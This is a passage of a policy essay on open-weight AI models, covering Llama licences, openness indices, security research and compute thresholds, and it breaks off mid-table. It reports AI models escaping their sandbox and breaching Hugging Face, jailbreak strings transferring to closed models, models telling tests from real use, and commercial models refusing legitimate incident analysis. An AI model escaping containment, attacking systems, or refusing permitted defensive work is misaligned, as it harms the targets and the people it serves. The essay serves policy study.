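Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, anyone who accepts the terms can use, copy, modify and redistribute the model for free. They get the weights and the code for running, training and fine-tuning it, but not the training data.

The terms were different for Meta's largest rivals. The few companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023, the month before the release, had to ask Meta for a licence, which Meta could refuse for any reason. Meta did not want a government agency to have that power to refuse permission. Because only the June figures counted, a startup that later grew to that size would keep its rights to the model.

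Meta also barred people from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model. The Alpaca team had improved a Meta model with text from an OpenAI model, and this clause ruled out the reverse. It helped keep outside improvements within Meta's family of models. Meta dropped the ban in the *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement*, and by 2026 Zuckerberg was publicly defending distillation. The 700 million limit is still in the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*.

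An attached policy listed forbidden uses. Many were crimes, such as fraud and human trafficking, but the list also covered military work, regulated drugs, spam, and the operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. Karen Sandler, who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, thought people could interpret these rules very subjectively. She asked whether a mass email would count as spam (Vaughan-Nichols, 2023, *Meta's Llama 2 is not open source*). If someone broke the rules, Meta could end their licence, and they would then have to delete the model. Meta can't see what people do with downloaded weights, so this threat would worry a company with lawyers much more than a scammer.

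A user would also lose the licence by claiming in a lawsuit against Meta, or anyone else, that Llama 2 or its outputs infringed the user's intellectual property. A publisher that built a product on Llama 2 and then suspected Meta of training the model on its books would have had to choose between the product and the lawsuit. It would also have had trouble confirming the suspicion. Meta had named seven datasets for the first LLaMA and the share of training text it took from each, but it published no such list for Llama 2.

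### "Open source" or merely available

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected within days. Its definition forbids a licence to discriminate against people, groups or fields of work. According to the Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, Meta broke this rule by restricting commercial use for some users and banning certain purposes.

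The rule exists because nobody can predict where software will turn out to be useful. The Linux operating system, for example, ended up in medical devices and rockets. Meta's bans on work with controlled substances and critical infrastructure could also block valuable projects. Even a requirement to obey the law causes problems where countries' laws conflict or a law is unjust. The Open Source Initiative did not mind Meta restricting its competitors, but it objected to Meta calling the result open source.

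EleutherAI, Meta's ally against licensing, took the same view. It praised Llama 2 for having Meta's most permissive licence yet but accused the company of spreading "misinformation" about it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at Hugging Face, was less critical, telling Fortune (2023) that Llama 2 was not fully open source but was far more open than usual.

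The dispute over the label "open source" mattered for regulation because legislators were considering exemptions for open-source AI, most importantly in the EU's AI Act. A company that could apply the label to a restricted product might escape some of the rules.

### What an open model still depends on

In August 2023 three critics of the technology industry published *Open (For Business)*, the fullest case against corporate openness (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023). David Gray Widder was a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, Meredith Whittaker led the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and Sarah Myers West worked at the AI Now Institute. The paper examines what a person would need to build and run a large AI system, and how much of that a company provides when it releases a model it calls open. A later version appeared in *Nature* in November 2024.

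Computing power was the hardest thing to get. Serving a popular model to the public can cost even more than training it. Most of the well-known open models of 2023 depended on large companies for computing power. Stability AI trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Amazon's cloud, and the Emirati developers of Falcon also used Amazon's cloud. BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained its language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer but ran the finished model on Amazon's cloud. Most developers also relied on CUDA, Nvidia's software for training models, which works only on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI had released an open-source alternative called Triton, but at the time it also worked only on Nvidia's chips.

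Raw text was easier to find. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes copies of web pages, and EleutherAI had combined 22 smaller collections into a free dataset called the Pile. But turning this text into good training data takes a lot of work. BigScience used 498 datasets for BLOOM and had people filter out spam and other junk.

Other workers label data and rate a model's answers so that the developer can train it to give better ones. OpenAI hired people in Kenya for this through an outsourcing firm, and they repeatedly had to read disturbing material for low pay. Companies published very little about such work. Widder and colleagues point out that people rarely criticised this silence as a lack of openness, even though the work shapes how a model behaves and few volunteer groups could afford it.

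The frameworks developers use to build models were free, but Meta and Google had created the two main ones. Most academic AI papers used Meta's PyTorch. Meta had moved it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, but three of its four lead contributors still worked for Meta and the fourth used to. Google had designed its framework, TensorFlow, to work well with the chips it rents out, so learning TensorFlow also prepared students to become Google customers.

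### How a company gains from other people's work

Zuckerberg expected Meta to benefit from improvements that outsiders made with its tools. A Google engineer argued in a leaked memo, which Widder and colleagues quote, that this had already happened with the first LLaMA. The engineer wrote that Meta had "garnered an entire planet's worth of free labor" because so many people were building on its design.

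Companies had already profited from open software in several ways. IBM invested $1 billion in Linux in 1999, largely to weaken Microsoft. Google gave away its phone operating system, Android. This attracted developers, whose apps attracted customers. Britain's competition regulator later concluded that the mobile market was effectively a duopoly. In 2019 Amazon built its own version of MongoDB, a popular open-source database, and sold it as a cloud service.

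The MongoDB case fits the argument poorly because the company that gave the software away was not the one that profited. Meta ran the same risk with Llama 2, and the license's limit of 700 million monthly users looks like an attempt to prevent that outcome. Amazon could offer the model to its customers, but as Meta's partner.

Android is not a very good comparison for Llama either. An app written for Android needs a lot of work before it will run on an iPhone, but a developer can often replace one language model with another fairly easily. After Llama 4 disappointed developers in 2025, many switched, increasingly to Chinese models, despite the unpaid work that had gone into Llama over the previous two years. Control of PyTorch has probably been worth more to Meta, because replacing a framework means rewriting code.

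The argument works better for companies that sell chips and cloud computing, which make money whichever model a customer runs.

It also anticipated how some companies would behave once they had attracted users. Wheeler, the former communications regulator, has since warned that technology companies use openness to grow and then close their systems to entrench themselves, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI began as a non-profit that encouraged its staff to publish their work, but by 2023 it kept even the size of GPT-4 secret. Mistral began as an open-source laboratory in 2023 but withheld the weights of Mistral Large early the next year, Chatham House notes. Meta did something similar with Muse Spark in 2026. Safety may explain some of these decisions, but so may commercial interest, since a popular company has more to sell.

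Widder and colleagues were just as suspicious of companies' calls for licensing. OpenAI wanted licences only for models much more capable than its own GPT-4, which they considered a way to hold off challengers. They also noted that Microsoft stood to benefit whichever side won, since its subsidiary GitHub lobbied for open-source exemptions in Europe while its partner OpenAI lobbied for licences.

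The campaigners were less convincing when they asked why a model that customers use through Microsoft's cloud would be less dangerous than a downloaded one, because they did not address the control a host keeps over its model.

### Measuring openness

Researchers were also trying to replace the label "open" with something they could check. Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023), in *Opening up ChatGPT*, compared 15 projects that offered open alternatives to ChatGPT. They rated each one as open, partly open or closed on 13 features:

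- **Availability:** the source code, the training data, the weights of the underlying model, and the data and weights from the later stage in which developers train a model on human ratings.
- **Documentation:** the licence, the explanation of the code, the description of the model's architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper and a data sheet.
- **Access:** a software package and an interface that other programs can use.

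Of the 15 projects compared, BigScience's chatbot models and Open Assistant, from the non-profit LAION, ranked highest for openness. Many of the others had fine-tuned existing models and inherited undocumented data. At most half of the projects shared any data from the human-rating stage, and none had a peer-reviewed paper. Falcon's developers advertised their models for commercial use, although they had used material from Baize, a project whose licence allowed only research. Even so, all 15 projects were significantly more open than ChatGPT.

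Liesenfeld and colleagues made their comparison in June 2023, a month before Llama 2 came out. They kept adding models, eventually more than 50, and their list became the European Open Source AI Index (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2025). In December 2025 the index described Mistral 3 as a heavyweight model that was "lightweight on openness."

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) measured how much companies disclose, whether or not they publish weights. Its co-authors included Sayash Kapoor, who had argued against licensing that summer. The index scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a developer reveals the size of its model. Meta came first with 54 points, and the average was 37. On the resources that go into a model, including data, labour and computing, developers of open models scored 53% on average and developers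 of closed ones 9%.

This was good news for the campaign, although a high score could mean several things. These are some of the results for Llama 2, GPT-4 and BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM that BigScience had trained to follow instructions:

| Share of questions satisfied, October 2023 | Llama 2 | BLOOMZ | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Labour | 29% | 86% | 14% |
| Computing | 57% | 14% | 14% |
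| Risks | 57% | 0% | 57% |
| Safeguards | 60% | 0% | 60% |

BigScience revealed more than Meta about its data and the people who worked on it, so BLOOMZ was the better choice for someone who wanted to know what had gone into a model. Meta gained its lead in other areas, partly by writing about risks and safeguards, as OpenAI did.

Meta has since lost its lead in transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies and gave Meta about half as many points as in 2024. New and stricter questions could explain part of the fall, but they applied to every company, and Meta still dropped from first place in 2023 to the bottom two of the six companies scored every year.

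Companies with open models still scored higher on the index on average, with about 50 points to 35 for the rest. But IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, which averaged 81, account for the whole difference. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models far more people used, averaged 30, which is below the average for closed developers. IBM and Meta, the AI Alliance's two founders, ended up far apart, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in the index's history. Writer, which does not publish the weights of its main model, was among the top three.

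Companies that publish a model's weights don't always explain how they made them. Of the 13 companies, only IBM released code that outsiders could use to train its model again.

### The dispute over training data

The Open Source Initiative wrote its rules when source code was enough to rebuild a program. An AI model also depends on its training data, so the organisation spent more than a year developing a new definition, which it published in October 2024. Under this definition, an open-source AI system must let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but does not have to publish all of the data.

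There are good reasons for this exception. A hospital that trains a model on patients' records can't post those records online, and much of the text on the web is under copyright. Copyright restrictions and legal uncertainty are holding back open-source language models funded by European governments, according to Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (2026). Publishing data can also hurt the people it came from. Widder and colleagues recount that Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand, told the public that simply giving away its data would let richer outsiders profit from it. The organisation instead uses a licence that keeps the data under Māori guardianship.

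The European Open Source AI Index takes the opposite position, that open-source generative AI must include full access to the sources of its training data. Without the data, outsiders can't easily tell whose work a company used, or remove harmful material and retrain the model. They also can't tell whether a model did well on a test because the questions were in its training data. None of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored disclosed enough to show whether this had happened.

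The requirement to provide "enough information" is also hard to check, because the surest way to find out whether a skilled person could build an equivalent model is to build one, which may cost millions of dollars. But a developer that publishes its data gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it over copyright. A strict definition would therefore put the most honest developers at greater risk of lawsuits than companies that reveal nothing.

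Meta's models failed to qualify as open source on simpler grounds. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* argues that the Llama 3 licences deny users basic freedoms, and that this is clear without the new definition. A commenter on the Initiative's forum later complained that Llama 4's terms excluded Europeans.

The critics eventually made some progress on the vocabulary. Meta presented Muse Spark Open as an "open-weight" model in October 2026, and the companies that wrote to Washington that July used the same term. The term implies less than "open source" and is more accurate.

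### Why critics of Big Tech could join the campaign

AI Now was on Mozilla's list of signatories in October 2023, less than three months after West and her colleagues published their paper attacking corporate openness. Amba Kak, who signed Mozilla's statement, had given them feedback on the paper. The two documents are compatible because Mozilla's signatories never claimed that publishing weights would be enough to stop a few companies from dominating AI.

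Widder and colleagues describe thorough openness as necessary for a level playing field, but not sufficient. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024) also accepts that openness is not a complete solution, and argues for public investment in digital infrastructure. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) write that openness brings in startups and researchers, but that technology giants can also use it to entrench themselves. Both can happen at once, because access to a finished model is a different kind of power from the ability to make the next one.

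Access is worth having even on Meta's terms. In 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice before it closed its programming model Codex to outside software. Liesenfeld and colleagues estimate that this made it impossible to reproduce at least 100 research papers. A researcher who had downloaded Llama 2 did not face that risk. She could also examine its weights, adapt it to another language and keep her data on her own computer, all without knowing what Meta had trained it on.

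Other groups released much more than Meta did. EleutherAI released GPT-Neo under a standard open-source licence, with the weights, training details and dataset. BigScience documented its training data, which covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. In 2024 the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published its OLMo models with their training data and code. These releases show that Meta had no technical need to keep Llama 2's data secret, though it was also a much more attractive target for lawsuits.

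Openness still left groups such as BigScience and EleutherAI with fewer resources than large companies. BigScience trained BLOOM on roughly 300 billion tokens, while Google reportedly used 3.6 trillion for PaLM 2, its main model in 2023. EleutherAI relied on support from companies, including Google. BigScience depended less on companies because it could train on a French public supercomputer. This is some evidence for Open Future's view that public infrastructure would do more than licences of either kind.

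Licensing would not have addressed these critics' complaint either, because it would have left the chips, data centres and private datasets with the companies that already had them.

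## The argument that openness improves security research

Opponents of licensing also argued that it would make AI less safe. They said that if governments kept the most capable models from being published, only the companies selling them could examine them closely, and outsiders would find fewer flaws. Mozilla's signatories asked for openness so that independent researchers could study what AI systems do. The argument relies heavily on the example of software, where publishing code has a good record.

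### The lesson from software

When a program's source code is public, anyone can look for flaws in it and report or fix them, including people the developer would never have thought of hiring. Secrecy protects a program less than it seems to, because attackers can probe it without reading its code, and code that many employees can see tends to leak. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs drew a similar conclusion about military ciphers in 1883. He argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key, which its users could easily change.

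In July 2023 six organisations, including Hugging Face and GitHub, applied this argument to AI in EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. One of their examples was Lensa, an app that turned people's photographs into glamorous portraits and tended to sexualise women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, whose training images were public and searchable, so a reporter could find images that encouraged this behaviour. With a closed model, the reporter would have seen the portraits but not the training images.

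Secrecy has not been a strong defence for closed models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2023 researchers working with open models found strings of text that made the models obey harmful requests, and that the attack also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights were private. The companies could then work on the weakness, but everyone else had learned of it too.

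### Where models differ from software

Seger and colleagues use a set of questions from an earlier paper by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe to judge whether publishing something helps attackers or defenders more. The questions are whether attackers could have got the knowledge anyway, whether each side can understand and use it, how many more people will work on defences, and whether a good fix exists and will reach the people who need it. By these criteria, publishing software flaws usually helps defenders more, because attackers can often find the flaws by themselves, a patch normally removes a flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch.

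The argument is weaker for AI models than for ordinary software, especially when it comes to fixing flaws. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but engineers often can't tell which of a model's billions of weights cause a problem. The cause may lie in the training data, and further training may make the bad behaviour rarer without getting rid of it.

A fix also has to reach every copy of a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

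People who run an open model may prefer to keep an old version, because a safety update often removes an ability, whereas a software patch usually protects the person who installs it. An attacker who runs the model to misuse it has no wish to install such an update. Anyone with the model's weights can also remove its safeguards, and developers cannot reliably prevent this. Kerckhoffs's rule is little help here, because it assumes that the defender still has a secret key.

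The software analogy supports publication when the danger is an honest mistake that outsiders might catch, but much less when the danger is that someone will misuse a model that works well.

### What researchers need

A good deal of safety research needs only a hosted service. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot gives biased answers can ask it thousands of questions and count. Other work needs more:

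| Research | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Testing a model's answers for bias or dangerous knowledge | Often just a hosted service |
| Testing how a model behaves after further training | Fine-tuning, through a flexible service or on downloaded weights |
| Interpretability | Weights, or something close to full access |
| Repeating an experiment after the developer retires the model | A saved copy of the weights |
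| Tracing bias or memorised text to its source | The training data as well as the model |
| Studying how abilities develop during training | Copies of the model saved along the way, and the order of the data |

Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. They record those calculations, change some of them and observe the effect, which is impossible if a service returns only text. Hosted services can also hinder harmless work. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites a project that simulated how people behave online, including abuse that most closed models would have suppressed.

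Governments benefit from this access too. UK AISI relies on open weights for some of the work of its own Model Transparency team.

Seger and colleagues thought in 2023 that publishing the largest models would help security research less than it seemed, because interpretability methods did not yet work on models that large and many academics lacked the computers to run them. That objection has weakened. Casper and colleagues report that the release of DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

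### Pythia

EleutherAI's Pythia, released in April 2023, is a good example of what researchers can do when they have access to more than a finished model. It consists of 16 language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, its public collection of text, and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. The eight models trained on each version received the same text in the same order.

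EleutherAI also saved each model 154 times during training, so the suite contains 2,464 snapshots. Ten of each model's snapshots come from the first 512 steps, when a model changes fastest, and the others are evenly spaced. Researchers can work out exactly which text a model had seen by any snapshot. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) found no earlier suite that allowed this, and they ran three experiments to show the new suite's uses.

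To test whether the balance of pronouns in the training data causes gender bias, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% of training for four of the models. They used the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. On a test of matching pronouns to occupations, all four became less likely to choose the stereotyped answer, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. General language ability fell only slightly. Since only the pronouns had changed, they must have caused the difference. Comparing two models from different companies could not have shown this, because the models would also have differed in many other ways.

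Another experiment tested when models memorise text, which matters for privacy and copyright because a model may repeat a person's details or a page of a novel word for word. Biderman and colleagues expected models to memorise more of what they read late in training. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. They found memorised passages spread evenly throughout training, in a pattern that closely fitted a Poisson process, the standard model of independent events that happen at a steady average rate. A developer therefore can't protect sensitive text by moving it to the start or end of training. The researchers suggested putting it at the start anyway, so that the developer can notice any memorisation before paying for the rest of the training.

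The third experiment tested when the frequency of a fact in the training data begins to affect a model's performance. About 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters started to do better on questions whose key terms had appeared more often, while smaller models mostly did not. Researchers could not have identified the timing of this change from the finished models alone.

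These experiments needed the training data, and two of them also needed the snapshots. Meta published neither for Llama 2, so Pythia is stronger evidence for EleutherAI's kind of openness than for Meta's.

Pythia is also weak evidence against a compute threshold. By the same rule of thumb as for LLaMA, the largest Pythia model took about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP to train, less than 1/4,000 of the 10<sup>26</sup> in the 2023 proposals. It would have fallen below even the lowest limit that Anderljung and colleagues suggested for open releases. Licensing threatened research on the weights of much larger models, and Pythia is not a substitute for those models if some abilities appear only at large scale.

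### The case for narrower access

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* came out in September 2023, a month before Mozilla's statement. Its lead author was Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, and her co-authors included Markus Anderljung. They accepted that open release had done more good than harm until then. But they expected that some models would soon be able to help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They argued that developers should not publish those models at first, though publication might become safe later if society had better defences.

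Their forecast was reasonable. Casper and colleagues note that by 2025 several closed developers were reporting that their models were approaching critical risk thresholds.

Seger and colleagues wanted to preserve most of the research benefits by other means. A developer could offer successively larger versions of a model through a hosted service and watch how people used each one. Having to keep adding safeguards between versions would be a warning against publishing the weights. This approach would delay the benefits, and competitors that skipped it might take the developer's customers.

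A developer could also let vetted researchers download the weights, or offer them a service with more freedom to fine-tune the model. Downloaded weights can leak, as LLaMA's did within about a week of Meta announcing the model. A service avoids this, but the developer may restrict it to protect its business as well as the public.

Members of the public could earn rewards for reporting problems. OpenAI had tried this with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 entries for $20,000 in prizes, but it learned little beyond what its own testers had already found. Outside auditors could look more deeply, but a company might choose friendly auditors. Seger and colleagues therefore suggested mandatory audits for large and potentially dangerous models, and an independent body to decide which researchers get access.

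Their proposals would cover much of the research that needs weights if this body existed and companies cooperated with it. The proposals would not suit people who don't know in advance that they will need access. Pythia's users did not need permission and could ask questions that EleutherAI had not thought of.

### The marginal-risk test

Supporters of open release had a different complaint about the evidence. Studies often found that an open model could help with something harmful without checking how much easier it made the harm. In February 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 co-authors set out a test for this. Several of the co-authors worked for members of the campaign, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. The test has six steps, which are easiest to follow with an example such as fraudulent emails:

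1. **Identify the threat.** Who would use an open model to write the emails, how, and with what resources?
2. **Measure the existing risk.** How much email fraud happens without open models?
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Spam filters, for instance, can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.
4. **Look for marginal risk.** How much more fraud do open models make possible than older tools or closed models do?
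5. **Consider new defences.** How easily could filters and habits adapt, perhaps with the help of AI?
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** What would change the answer?

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies, on subjects including voice-cloning scams, disinformation and biological weapons. Six were incomplete, so none of them could show by itself that open models had increased the risk to society, though this did not make them wrong. On biology, for example, an open model could supply accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so could the internet. Two studies from January 2024, by the RAND Corporation and OpenAI, had found that the language models of the time did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack.

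Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to two cases and got opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for finding security flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, the models ran on ordinary phones and laptops, and there had already been victims.

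An incomplete study leaves the size of a risk unknown, and the two sides drew different conclusions from that. The campaign could say that nobody had shown open language models to be especially dangerous. Supporters of licensing could answer that the next model might not be safe either, since nobody had shown that it was, and that its developer couldn't withdraw it after release. The baseline also matters, because if evaluators compare each open model only with the last one, the total risk may keep growing even though each release adds only a little. The test also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge.

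In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reported that most evaluations still did not systematically compare open models with what was already available.

The low rating for software flaws depended on the assumption that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools than attackers. Hugging Face had reason to doubt that assumption in July 2026.

### The breach of Hugging Face

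The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems that month got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several groups of servers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its website.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had weakened their refusals to measure the most they could do. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that kept them off the internet.

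Hugging Face wanted to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models it tried first refused because the log was full of real attack commands, and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. Hugging Face then ran an open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on its own servers. This let it finish the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

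This is probably the campaign's best real example of open weights helping a defender. It also suggests that defenders don't always need the strongest model, since GLM-5.2 trailed the leading models at hacking when it was released. But GLM-5.2 helped explain a break-in rather than prevent one, and criminals can download it too.

The breach is weaker evidence against restricting access in general. Hugging Face wrote that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. OpenAI later admitted the company to its trusted access programme for security teams, which is close to what Seger and colleagues had recommended. If Hugging Face had belonged to such a programme before the breach, it might have managed without GLM-5.2, though it would have had to send sensitive data to another company during the attack.

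The attackers in this case were closed models, so keeping weights private had not been enough to contain them. OpenAI later wrote, in a heading of its technical report, that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. It had left those safeguards off for the test, but a developer that publishes weights cannot make anyone turn them on.

### Amodei's reply

Nvidia soon used the breach to argue for open models. On 27 July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 25 other companies, calling such models "defensive assets, not liabilities", as Axios reported. Amodei published his statement on open weights the same day, disputing that broad access helps defenders. He also did not accept the open-weights letter's claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

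He proposed mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models to settle the matter. According to the statement on Anthropic's website, the tests would cover hacking, biological risks and problems with the model's own goals and behaviour. They would have to be worldwide to work, and he thought China might agree to some cooperation because AI-made biological weapons would threaten it too. He left open what should happen to a model that failed.

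Despite the quarrel over the letter, Amodei agreed with Kapoor and colleagues that people were making claims about open models without enough evidence. Kapoor and colleagues mainly asked researchers to supply it, whereas Amodei would require evidence before each release.

Testing a model can show whether it can plan an attack, but not how quickly hospitals or software companies would respond, and the marginal-risk test requires both. Model tests are also becoming less reliable because frontier models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

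In July, the British government's UK AISI found that the safeguards on recent open models barely hindered its hacking evaluations. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others. Those prices are low enough for a small company to check its own network, or for a criminal to attack it. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence about whether attackers or defenders would win.

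### Can open research make open models safer?

By 2026 some people who had disagreed over openness were working on this question together. Elizabeth Seger, Rishi Bommasani, and researchers from Hugging Face and the UK's AI Security Institute all co-authored the paper by Casper and colleagues. They identify 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open weights and find little research on safety tools for such models. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. This fits the earlier finding that sexual images were the area where open models clearly added risk.

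One of the more promising safeguards is to remove dangerous material from the training data. A model that learned little about pathogens has less knowledge for an attacker to recover. AISI tested this with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as safeguards added after training, without much loss of performance. Casper and colleagues add that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

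This supports the campaign's claim that open research can produce safeguards and counts somewhat against Amodei's doubts. But closed developers can do such research too. AISI notes that Anthropic got similar results from filtering, and in his statement Amodei mentions other work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on making open-weight models safer.

Filtering does not always work. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found it ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. It seems to work better for whole fields of science than for general behaviors such as rudeness or answering harmful requests. In October 2026 AISI found that filtering was effective in open-weight models of proteins, but that fine-tuning might remove the protection.

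Information about hacking may be even harder to filter out, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. A model trained without any information about break-ins would not have helped Hugging Face in July.

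## How a compute threshold works and where it fails

A law that requires tests, audits or licences for the most capable models has to define which models those are. Most of the 2023 proposals used training compute to do this. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold for its reporting requirement at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the EU's AI Act later set one at 10<sup>25</sup>.

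### Why regulators chose compute

A regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. But before a training run starts, the developer has to decide how large the model will be and how much text it will learn from. Those two numbers give a good estimate of the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

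The hardware also provides a way to estimate training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip running at top speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. Meta used 2,048 of these chips for three weeks to train the largest LLaMA, so they could have performed about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The formula gives a little under half of that, which is reasonable because chips never run at top speed for weeks. A cloud company can therefore roughly check a customer's reported compute against its own rental records, without seeing the model.

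Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly affects rich developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that governments can detect large collections of chips and deny people access to chips, partly because few companies supply them.

A compute threshold makes sense only if compute is related to danger. The two are linked through loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss falls predictably as compute grows, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, conceded that small models sometimes beat larger ones but pointed out that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Heim and Koessler think this also makes a threshold hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute to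 stay under it will end up with a weaker model. That is true as long as the developer's methods stay the same.

### Four models and two lines

The formula gave about 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for LLaMA 65B. It also works for LLaMA's successors and for Falcon 180B, a larger version of the Emirati model that Kapoor and Narayanan had cited.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10<sup>25</sup> | Share of 10<sup>26</sup> |
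|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 8.4% | 0.84% |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 38% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 380% | 38% |

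Falcon 180B probably took more compute than any other open-weight model of 2023, but it used less than a twenty-fifth of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A licence requirement at that level would not have applied to any open model available at the time. The strictest limit Anderljung and colleagues suggested for open releases, 10<sup>24</sup> operations, would have covered Falcon 180B but neither of the 2023 Llama models.

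By the summer of 2024, the choice of threshold had started to matter. Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the compute set by the EU's threshold, but well under half of that set by the American one. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) complained that no government had justified its threshold over a higher or lower one, and noted that no model then in use met the American threshold.

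Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for example, uses 42 billion per token. To reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in this first stage of training, Meta would have needed about 400 trillion tokens, some 25 times as many as it used for Llama 3.1. So Muse Spark Open very probably fell below the 2023 threshold too.

### Better algorithms

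Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, through cleaner data, better model designs and better training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

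C = k × log(F) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, from the LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach the same capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, each year.

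Suppose a dangerous ability needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP when a government set its threshold at that level. The table shows how much compute the same ability would need later, at the central rate and at the rates implied by each of two Llama families alone.

| Years after the line was set | 4 times less each year (Llama 2) | 6 times less each year (average) | 20 times less each year (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
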